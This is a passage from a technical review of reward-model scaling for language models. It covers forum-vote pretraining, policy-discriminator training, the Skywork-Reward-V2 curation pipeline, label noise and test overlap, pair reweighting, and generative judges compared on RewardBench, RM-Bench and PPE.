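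A better starting point tends to help most when preference pairs are scarce. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues took a 72-billion-parameter model trained on forum votes and trained it further on ordinary preference pairs. Starting from this model raised accuracy on a mathematics test by 6.9 points with 7,000 ordinary pairs, but by 3.4 points with 800,000. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that more data could change how some models behave, and the differences between base models in their study might likewise shrink with a larger dataset.

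Larger models are modestly better at predicting which of two responses people will choose. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on this task. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.2% on helpfulness, from 63.5% to 67.1% on harmlessness and from 60.7% to 62.9% on summaries. The average gain is about 0.8 points per doubling of model size, close to the 0.5 points in Bai and colleagues' formula.

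### Why the preference results were flat

One obvious explanation for the flat results on preferences is that the test labellers disagree or are careless. Wang and colleagues give an example from the Chatbot Arena choices. The prompt asks the model to prove or disprove that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The user preferred an answer that "proved" the statement over one that gave a correct counterexample, in which 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The reward model favoured the counterexample, so its choice was scored as an error. A handful of selected cases cannot show how common such labels are.

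Random errors in the labels limit how far the loss can fall, but they don't explain why it stopped falling before it reached that limit. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 2 million StackExchange pairs correctly predicted 63.1% of Chatbot Arena choices, while one trained on 800,000 pairs from a public preference collection predicted 65.5%. Since the second model did better, the first had not reached the highest accuracy that noise in those choices allows.

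Overconfidence could partly explain the rise in loss on some tests. Suppose a reward model agrees with 65% of the test labels and the gap between its two scores is the same for every pair. The loss is lowest, at 0.65, when the gap is 0.62. If training widens the gap to 2, the loss rises to 0.83 with no change in accuracy. Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, however, because in a separate analysis Wang and colleagues rescaled the gaps to fit each test set, and more training data still brought no improvement.

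They favour another explanation, a mismatch between what forum users vote for and what the test labellers prefer, which is clearest for length. HelpSteer2's annotators rated five qualities, and as training went on, the loss rose on the two most closely tied to length, verbosity and complexity. The reward model was giving less credit for length, which made it worse at predicting labels that depended on it.

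An experiment with two automatic judges supports this explanation. Reward models from different points in training each picked the best of 256 answers from the same language model, and the average length of their picks fell as training progressed. On Arena-Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is told only to choose the best answer from a human perspective, the largest reward model did best after just 0.6 million pairs, and its results were worse with further training.

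### What style control recovered

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues measured four features of each answer: its length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature they divided the difference between the two answers by their sum and then put the features on a common scale. Before this last step, answers of 300 and 100 words would have a length difference of 200/400 = 0.5. They then combined style with the reward model's scores:

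$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

Here $D$ is the gap between the two scores and $Z$ contains the four style differences. For each reward model and test set, they chose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best predicted the test labels, and compared the result with a version in which $\beta$ was zero. If a test's labellers prefer long answers, the second term adds that preference to every reward model's predictions, so a reward model is no longer penalised when its own scores don't favour length.

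Style control substantially changed the results on the choices of Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4, and the effect grew with training data and model size. With style control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better overall than the 7-billion-parameter one, an advantage that did not appear in the uncorrected results. The larger model remained slightly behind on GPT-4's choices.

Even with style control, more training data brought no visible benefit on these tests. Wang and colleagues call this an open question and suspect that forum votes conflict with the test labels in other ways that four simple features cannot capture. The lack of improvement on HelpSteer2 is especially hard to explain. Careless labelling does not account for it, because trained annotators labelled the data under strict quality control. Nor does a preference for long, heavily formatted answers, because style control hardly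 changed the results.

The learning process shows why length is so influential. Wang and colleagues divided held-out forum pairs by whether the chosen answer was the longer or the shorter one. When the chosen answer was longer, accuracy was already 82% very early in training and stayed near that level. When the chosen answer was shorter, accuracy began at 57% and grew logarithmically with the amount of data.

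The reward model quickly learned a rule that worked for most pairs, then learned the exceptions during the rest of training. Average accuracy can hide this later progress. For example, if the longer answer wins in 60% of pairs and overall accuracy starts at 72%, a 10-point gain on the pairs where the shorter answer wins raises overall accuracy by only 4 points.

Training on forum data helped models predict preferences once they were trained further on people's choices. A 72-billion-parameter model trained only on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 predicted 62.2% of Chatbot Arena users' choices. Starting from the forum-trained model raised this to 65.5%. With 800,000 preference pairs, starting from the forum-trained model added only 0.7 points. The forum-trained model had apparently learned to recognise qualities that people care about, but needed examples of how the new labellers weighed them.

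### Learning to recognise which policy wrote an answer

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* proposes POLAR, a method for expanding reward-model training without votes or preference labels. The method starts with answers to the same prompt from many language models. The reward model receives the prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and learns to give a higher score when both answers come from the same language model.

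A second stage adds human judgements. People rank three answers to a prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. The model therefore needs a good answer to compare the others with whenever it is used.

Under the POLAR team's formula for the first-stage loss, $L = 0.9 \cdot N^{-0.0425}$, a tenfold increase in the number of parameters $N$ multiplies the loss by

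$$10^{-0.0425} \approx 0.907$$

which is a reduction of about 9%. From 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, the formula gives a drop from 0.373 to 0.338. In terms of probability, this is like going from 69% to 71% confidence in the correct choice on a typical pair. Halving the loss would take a model about 12 million times as large. These figures extrapolate beyond the model sizes in the fit.

A lower loss in the first stage means that the reward model is better at telling language models apart, but not necessarily at predicting what people like. If one language model opens every answer with a greeting and another does not, the reward model can lower its loss by learning to spot the greeting, but this doesn't help it judge which answer is better. Other differences, such as how often a language model makes arithmetic mistakes, do affect quality. The loss doesn't show which kind of difference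 the reward model has learned.

The experiments support this. Going from 1.8 billion to 7 billion parameters should lower the first-stage loss by nearly 6% if the formula still holds, but the larger model did no better on the preference tests, although it trained better policies. Similarly, reward models that skipped the first stage were competitive on the preference tests but produced worse policies.

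POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model beat a 72-billion-parameter version of WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. The result doesn't isolate the effect of POLAR's first stage of training, because the test gave POLAR the top-ranked answer as a reference. The POLAR team also tried giving the reference to the competing reward models and reported whichever result was better, but those models had not been trained to use one. In creative writing, where POLAR scored 85.5% against 57.9% for the best competitor, the reference may have given POLAR a lot of information about the labellers' taste.

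### Later work without preference labels

Several papers from 2026 continue the search for training data that people do not have to label. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built comparisons from the beginnings and continuations of ordinary web documents. They report that training on 11 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical web text brought steady gains on both versions of RewardBench, for base models of different families and sizes. Gains from so little text, compared with the roughly 30 billion tokens used in *WorldPM*, suggest that the base models already had much of the relevant knowledge and that the training mainly made it available for scoring.

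Work on images supports the same conclusion. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) left a model for images and text unchanged and trained only a small linear layer to score a web caption above an altered version. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points when the linear layer read the hidden state from an intermediate layer of the model instead of the last one. An apparent capacity limit can therefore come from where the linear layer is attached, and a team can check this before paying for a larger base model.

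Li and colleagues also trained two such scoring layers on separate halves of the same data. They had the same benchmark score but differed by 6.4 points at judging whether a description mentioned things that were not in the image.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and compared the quality of the resulting policies. Among judges that answered directly, the largest produced the best policy. Among those that reasoned first, larger judges also generally produced much better policies, but the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

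## When poor data cause the plateau

The fourth premise of the ceiling argument fails if a plateau comes from a data limit, which more, broader or better-labelled preference pairs would lift. The strongest evidence for such a limit is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which argues that open reward models had stalled because of their training data. The team kept the base model and loss of one of its earlier reward models but changed the data, and the average score on seven tests rose from 69.1% to 85.8%.

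### Too few pairs, too narrow a range, wrong labels

A dataset can have too few pairs, cover too narrow a range or have poor labels, and adding pairs should produce a different result in each case.

If a dataset has too few pairs, adding more of the same kind will raise accuracy on similar test pairs by roughly the same amount with each doubling. If its range is too narrow, adding similar pairs will help only on familiar material. Shen and colleagues saw this on RewardBench, where enlarging a dataset often left the score unchanged, while switching to a different dataset raised it.

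The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. Random errors partly cancel out, but the reward model needs more labels to learn the same preference. Reversing a random share $e$ of the labels shrinks the majority's margin on each pair to $1-2e$ times its former size, so learning a close preference takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many with 10% of the labels reversed, 6 times with 30% and 25 times with 40%. Systematic errors don't cancel out. If labellers never check facts and tend to pick the more confident answer, the reward model learns to favour confident answers too, and more labels from the same people only reinforce this bias.

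| What is wrong with the data | More pairs of the same kind | Pairs of a new kind | Correct labels on the old pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few pairs | Steady gain per doubling | Some gain | Little change |
| Too narrow a range | Gain on familiar material only | Gain on the new material | Little change |
| Random label errors | Slow gain | Slow gain if the labels are no better | Gain |
| Systematic label errors | No gain, or a loss | Depends on the new labels | Gain |

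Most datasets have more than one of these problems, and one can hide another. Adding pairs may do nothing until someone corrects the labels.

### How the Skywork team curated 40 million pairs

The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% contained prompts or answers written by language models, and about 73% concerned information seeking or coding. The team then curated the data in two stages, selecting, relabelling or removing pairs before training. A revised account appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

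In the first stage, language models wrote notes on each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from an answer, and a short guideline for judging it. Fewer than 20 trained annotators used these notes to check pairs. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other points, but had to make the final judgement themselves. They prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in total.

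The human-checked pairs guided a cycle that the team ran eight times:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, and test it on the human-checked pairs.
2. For each human-checked pair, search the pool for similar ones, taking more where the reward model did badly. If it ranked the pair wrongly, the search returned eight. If it ranked the pair correctly with probability $p$, the search returned $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% confidence and one at 95%.
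3. Have several language models label the new pairs and combine their votes. Each prompt included similar human-labelled pairs as examples.
4. Add the newly labelled pairs to the data for the next round.

This stage yielded about a million pairs. The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions automatically. The team trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. About 26 million pairs passed, and the team trained the final reward models on them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

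A filter of this kind could keep labels that match the reward models' own mistakes. To check, the team asked people to judge random samples. These reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept, and with the reversed label in 92% of the cases where it rejected the original. A filter built from two older Skywork reward models did much worse, at 71% and 60%.

By the same figures, about 41% of the public labels in the original pool would contradict human judgement if all 14 million discarded pairs resembled the sample of reversals. Even if those errors were random, it would take about 30 labels from that pool to match one clean label on a close pair.

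### Results with the same base model and loss

The table compares the main 8-billion-parameter model with two earlier models. One is a Skywork model built on the same version of Llama and trained on about 80,000 pairs. The other is INF-ORM, the best of the earlier open models.

| Test | Earlier Skywork, 8B | INF-ORM, 70B | Skywork-V2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.1% | 95.1% | 96.4% |
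| RewardBench 2 | 71.8% | 76.5% | 84.1% |
| PPE, users' choices | 62.2% | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 62.5% | 64.4% | 83.4% |
| RMB | 66.6% | 70.5% | 86.4% |
| RM-Bench | 64.7% | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| JudgeBench | 62.9% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Average | 69.1% | 73.8% | 85.8% |

Even the version with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2%, ahead of INF-ORM with about 40 times as many.

Before 2025, good scalar reward models scored about 64% on these pairs from Chatbot Arena. If the 77.3% result on users' choices is genuine, the noise ceiling was at least 13 points higher, so disagreement among users did not limit those models to 64%. A score of 77.3% would require two users to agree on at least 65% of the pairs, which is less than the agreement among the InstructGPT labellers.

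### Which part of the curation helped

The team tested the effects of curation using an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs. The next table gives the average test score of reward models trained on all the data collected up to each round of the first stage.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All collected pairs, original labels | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
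| Filtered by a reward model and language models, without human examples | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Filtering only removes pairs, so the gap of almost 7 points between the first and third rows at round 8 cannot come from more pairs or a wider range of them. Wrong labels had been limiting the reward model's accuracy. With better labels, additional pairs did help. The third row rises by 8 points over the eight rounds, while the first rises by 2. Reversing the rejected labels added another 4 points by the end, as one would expect if most of them were wrong.

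Other results support this. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage brought almost no improvement. A reward model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9%, slightly below the 69.4% of the best single dataset. By contrast, a model trained on curated pairs overtook INF-ORM after only 1.8% of the data, or about 290,000 pairs. Choosing those pairs required the whole pipeline, so that figure understates the work involved.

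The team compared curation methods by starting from the same initial data and varying only the first round. Curation by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation added 2.3 points, and giving the language models similar human-labelled pairs as examples added 0.9.

What the human annotators had to work with mattered a great deal. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions:

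| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The notes and guidelines as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided labelling may only reflect that difference. The gain from tool-assisted labelling is much too large for that difference to explain. A team that had tried only the usual method, showing people two answers and asking which is better, could have concluded that human labels no longer helped.

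These comparisons cover one round of an eight-round process in which each round depends on the one before. The team did not rerun the whole process removing one component at a time, so the individual gains don't show how much each component contributed to the final model.

### Overlap with the tests

Some researchers doubted the results. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, pointed out that Skywork had not released its training data and that scores had jumped on every test at once. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the first version of the team's earlier dataset had overlapped with RewardBench, and the team removed 4,957 pairs in the second version for that reason.

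Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an odd instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times. When he removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which don't affect whether an answer is right, most of the Skywork models lost about 5 points. The experimental model that also used the reversed pairs had the highest scores before the change, but it lost 13.6 points and fell behind the main model.

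The extra loss, about 14 questions, suggests that this experimental model had adapted to the test's wording, though the test is too small to prove it. Wang, who also leads work on a competing dataset, acknowledged that his check was imperfect. The main model, which averaged 85.8%, lost 4.6 points, so the check casts little doubt on it.

He also noted that Llama did much better than Qwen3 when trained on the same preference data, and suggested that something in Llama's earlier training might have interacted with those pairs. Trained on the 26 million pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 85.8% and the Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 79.3%. But a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model reached 82.8%, so high scores were not limited to Llama.

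The team's searches for shared phrases give one reason to doubt that overlap explains the gains. A more general reason is that any test material in the public pool would also have been in the uncurated data, and training on millions of uncurated pairs hardly helped. Overlap might have inflated the scores somewhat, but it is a poor explanation for the advantage of curated over uncurated data.

### Shared biases and remaining errors

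Language models supplied most of the labels in the curated data and helped to label some of the tests. If the training and test labels favour the same style of answer, a reward model can score well by learning to favour that style. When the Skywork team combined the language models it had used as annotators into one judge, that judge averaged 86.0%, almost the same as the main reward model. The reward model may therefore have partly learned the annotator models' preferences.

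This can't account for the whole improvement. The main model also beat INF-ORM on tests whose labels don't depend on a language model's preferences, by 13 points on PPE's user choices, 19 on PPE's checkable answers and 10 on JudgeBench. It agreed with a private set of human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

The Skywork team also observed that test pairs tend to have a clear winner. Its annotators had favoured such pairs and thrown out those they could not decide, so the training data resembled the tests in this respect. The improvement may be smaller on contested pairs.

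Curation left a clear weakness on precise instructions. The main model scored 66.2% on that part of RewardBench 2, well above earlier scalar models, but a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on the same 26 million pairs scored only 49.1%. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 81.9% for a judge that checks answers against written criteria, compared with 64.1% for a Skywork reward model. The prompts and answers evidently contain enough information to do better, but these experiments did not test whether a scalar model could learn to use it from different pairs.

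### When the new pairs reward something else

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller dataset of about 40,000 pairs, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. It is a useful comparison because the researchers kept the base model fixed at 70 billion parameters. Specialists labelled the technical and multilingual pairs. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs on which even the three closest judgements were far apart.

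| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork dataset | 73.6% | 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, all pairs | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, general, science and code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only | 82.4% | 69.4% |

A model trained on about 8,000 multilingual pairs scored higher on both tests than one trained on the full 40,000, probably because the full set combined English and multilingual pairs whose annotators had rewarded length differently. The model trained on the English pairs preferred a short correct answer to a short wrong one 85% of the time, but only 60% of the time when the wrong answer was long. For the multilingual model, the figures were 85% and 78%.

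A model trained only on the pairs about code scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding problems. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because the annotators had followed instructions to consider comments and coding style, while JudgeBench's answers depend only on whether the program works. If so, more pairs labelled to the same standard would not fix the mismatch, even if every annotator applied that standard perfectly.

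A very large dataset can still be too narrow. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the main Skywork-V2 model on 291 comparisons between an answer written with stored memories about the user and one written without them. The reward model matched people's choices 52.9% of the time, while always picking the answer without memories would have matched them 55.0% of the time. When the model could see the memories, it chose the answer that used them in 81% of comparisons, compared with 45% for people. It had apparently learned to reward the use of any information in the prompt, even information people would prefer to have left out.

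Curating data to remove one bias can also introduce the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-V2 series, on school mathematics. They lengthened correct solutions from about 170 words to about 480 without changing the result. This made an older reward model more likely to prefer the correct solution to a wrong one, but made several newer models less likely to. The newer models' training data had been chosen to discourage a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

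They also found that all five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with an admission of uncertainty. For length and uncertainty, they reduced the bias by removing one direction from the network's hidden state, without retraining. This suggests that the networks already had the information needed for a better judgement but gave some of it the wrong weight.

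### Reweighting the pairs already collected

A team can also change how much each existing pair counts in training. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice* to make a model rely less on length and formatting. They used a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters and about 74,500 pairs from the earlier Skywork dataset. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct in RM-Bench's Easy pairs and wrong in its Hard pairs. With ordinary training, the model scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, which is worse than guessing.

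The method, which its developers call patterning, estimates how each training pair affects each kind of test pair. It samples many slightly altered copies of the trained network and records their losses. If copies that do better on a particular training pair also tend to do better on the Hard test pairs, giving that training pair more weight should improve the Hard score. For test group $i$ and training pair $j$, the estimated effect is

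$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}(\phi_i,\ \ell_j - L)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the test group, $\ell_j$ the loss on the training pair and $L$ the average training loss. A negative value means that extra weight on the pair should lower the test loss. The researchers then chose the changes they wanted in the test losses, $d\mu$, and calculated a weight for every training pair:

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

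Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of effects, which gives the smallest reweighting that should produce the desired changes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that reweighting. The main target was a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs. They then retrained the reward model from scratch.

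| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Target for three difficulty levels | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Separate targets for each subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The Hard score rose by 14.2 points with no new pairs, so neither the number of pairs nor the network's design had limited it to 42%. But the Easy score fell by almost as much, so average accuracy hardly changed.

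The Easy score dropped by 44 points on harmless requests that a model should answer, partly because the method had sharply reduced the weight of about 2,100 training pairs in which a full answer beat a short refusal. It apparently did this because the winning answers were so much longer. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight recovered about two thirds of the loss and left the gain on Hard intact.

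The weights also raised the Hard score by 16.0 points on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and by 13.6 on one with 27 billion, but by only 2.8 on a Llama model. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, so the gain is partly on the pairs the method targeted. They had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, and scores on that benchmark fell.

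Training on the curated Skywork data did better than this on all three levels at once. A Llama model trained on the earlier 80,000 pairs scored 70.5% on Easy, 74.2% on Normal and 49.3% on Hard. The same base model trained on the 26 million curated pairs scored 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5%. Reweighting can correct a preference for style learned from the old pairs, but it can't supply examples missing from them.

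### Relabelling the model's errors

When accuracy stops rising, a team can use the blind relabelling described for RewardBench to find out whether better data might help. The judges need the right expertise and tools, but they only have to relabel a sample of the reward model's errors.

Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate and the team relabels 200 of its errors. The new judges support the original label on 90 pairs, side with the reward model on 50 and split about evenly on 60. The model's 20 points of test error then consist of about 9 points of real mistakes, 5 points of wrong test labels and 6 points of disagreement. Even a perfect predictor could score no more than about 89% on these labels. With a sample of 200 errors, the 9-point estimate has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

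The team should also relabel some pairs that the reward model seemed to get right. A model trained on flawed labels may agree with wrong labels in the test set, and checking only its errors would miss these pairs. Each wrong label lowers the score that a perfect predictor could reach on the original labels.

If people split evenly on nearly all the pairs the reward model gets wrong, the model is at its noise ceiling and adding more pairs of any kind would not help. If people mostly uphold the original labels, the obstacle might still be the network's capacity or the method. To test for a data limit, the team can set aside half of the errors where the label was upheld, find or collect well-labelled training pairs that resemble the other half, and retrain the same base model with the same loss. If accuracy rises on the half set aside, the data were limiting accuracy. Training a second copy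 with an equal number of ordinary pairs added instead would show whether the original data had too little variety or too few pairs. Correcting the labels of similar pairs already in the training set would test for label errors.

The nearest published evidence is the Skywork team's relabelling of its human-checked pairs, which compared several ways of labelling with the original human judgements.

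| Method | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

On objective pairs, unaided people disagreed with the original labels 19% of the time, compared with 7% for the best method. Much of the disagreement that had looked unavoidable was therefore error that better information could remove. The rise on subjective pairs is harder to interpret, because the original annotators had followed a written guideline for each pair. The language models may have learned that guideline's priorities from examples of the annotators' choices, without getting any closer to what users prefer.

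## Changing the judge: written reasoning, rubrics and checkable answers

Better data raised a scalar reward model's accuracy far above its plateau, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the method must change. A different kind of judge could still be more accurate with the same data, or catch errors that a scalar model would miss with any amount of data. Proposed replacements range from judges that write out their reasoning to rewards that need no learned judge.

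### Why a single pass may not be enough

A scalar reward model computes its score in a single pass through the network. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so an intermediate result passes through at most 32 layers of computation before the score, whether the answer is a greeting or a three-page proof.

Some errors take a longer calculation to find. To work out what a program prints after a loop has run 50 times, a judge generally has to follow the variables through each round. A judge that writes out its reasoning can record the values after each round and use them to work out the next. Each word it writes also passes through all of the model's layers, so the calculation can grow with the length of the text.

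This argument doesn't apply to every long answer. A proof with one false step in 30 may need only 30 separate checks, which a network can do in parallel, and many coding mistakes are visible in the code itself. A scalar model could learn to spot both from enough pairs. Written reasoning should help most when an error can be found only after several dependent steps, and least when the verdict depends on a fact the network never learned or on a labeller's taste.

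### How a generative reward model reaches a verdict

The judge in *RM-R1* receives a prompt with two answers and first classifies the task as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning task, such as maths or code, it solves the problem and compares both answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes weighted criteria, compares the answers on each and names a winner.

Written reasons are easier to inspect than a score, but they can be wrong. On a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It then rejected a bare list of symptoms, partly because the list included vision loss, a known complication of the disease that the judge labelled atypical.

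The training signal is usually an ordinary preference label. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if it names the labeller's choice and −1 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then makes judgements like the successful ones more likely. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a judge that guesses at random still gets a reward of 1 half the time. Wrong labels mislead a generative judge much as they mislead a scalar one, and both have the same noise ceiling.

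### Pooling several judgements

A generative judge can judge the same pair several times with different wording each time, and the majority verdict can decide. A scalar model returns the same score every time, so repeating it adds nothing. If each judgement is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the majority of an odd number $n$ of judgements is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

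With $p = 0.7$ and three independent judgements, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. But judgements by the same network are not independent, because they share its gaps in knowledge and biases. The table compares a judge whose errors are independent with a hypothetical judge that is always wrong on a fifth of the pairs and right 87.5% of the time on the rest. A single judgement from either is right 70% of the time.

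| Judgements per pair | Independent errors | Always wrong on 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| 31 | 99.0% | 80.0% |

When votes share errors, nearly all the gain comes from the first few votes, and accuracy can't pass 80%. Voting can also lower accuracy: on a pair that the judge gets right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%. Voting removes random variation in the judge's reasoning, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes consistently or settle a disagreement among labellers.

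### Three generative reward models from 2025

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The judge writes principles for each prompt, then critiques the answers, then gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, it received a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-GRM was trained on 1.27 million examples in a first stage of fine-tuning and 237,000 in reinforcement learning.

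The DeepSeek team also trained a scalar model from the same base model, using all the data compatible with it. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods.

| Test | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| PPE, users' choices | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% |

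The averages are close, but the scalar model scored 7 points higher on checkable answers, where written reasoning should have been most useful according to the argument about long calculations.

Voting improved DeepSeek-GRM's scores, but with diminishing returns. A single sampled judgement averaged 67.9%, eight votes 70.6% and 32 votes 71.0%. That is a gain of 0.9 points per doubling up to eight votes and 0.2 points per doubling after that. Using a sampled judgement as the baseline also makes the gain from voting look larger. When the judge always chose its most probable next word, one judgement scored 69.9%, only 1.1 points below the 32-vote result. The best result, 72.8%, came from training a scalar model to recognise sound judgements and counting only the half of the 32 judgements that it rated highest.

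RM-R1 was trained on fewer than 100,000 preference pairs. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.2% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 77.4% for the same base model trained on the same pairs to give a verdict without reasoning. The reasoning version's lead was 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB.

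Those two models differed in more than reasoning, because RM-R1 also had the stronger models' judgements and a different training algorithm. With no reinforcement learning and only the pairs used for imitation, the version that reasoned still scored higher, at 79.2% against 76.6%. A version of RM-R1 built on a model already trained to reason scored 91.8% on the maths part of RM-Bench and 74.1% on code, compared with about 73% and 63% for the best earlier models. These results fit the argument for written reasoning much better than DeepSeek-GRM's do.

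Training J1 required no human labels. Its 22,000 training pairs came from 17,000 chat prompts and 5,000 maths problems. The worse answer to a chat prompt was a language model's reply to a distorted version of that prompt, and the worse answer to a maths problem was one with a wrong result. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

Whitehouse and colleagues started their larger judge from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Training raised its accuracy from 85.4% to 93.3% on RewardBench, from 69.5% to 82.7% on RM-Bench and from 65.7% to 72.9% on the part of PPE with checkable answers. On the part of PPE based on users' choices, accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Training the judge to reason about planted flaws and wrong results apparently did little to help it predict what Chatbot Arena users like.

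J1's verdict can also depend on the order of the two answers. Scalar models don't have this weakness because they score each answer separately. When the researchers swapped the order, the 70-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on 22% of PPE's checkable pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter judge on 37%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that scores answers one at a time. At 70 billion parameters, it got 65.0% of those pairs right, compared with 61.2% for the ordinary version when a verdict had to be right in both orders. It gave tied scores on 14% of pairs.

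### Comparison with the best scalar models

On most shared tests, the main Skywork-Reward-V2 model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scored higher than any of these judges. The table also includes DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model that Whitehouse and colleagues used as a judge without further training.

| Judge | Parameters | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE, users' choices | PPE, checkable answers |
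|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 27 billion | 88.5% | – | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| RM-R1, built on a reasoning model | 32 billion | 90.9% | 83.9% | – | – |
| J1 | 70 billion | 93.3% | 82.7% | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 90.6% | 88.6% | 68.0% | 76.5% |
| Skywork-V2 (scalar) | 8 billion | 96.4% | 92.8% | 77.3% | 83.4% |

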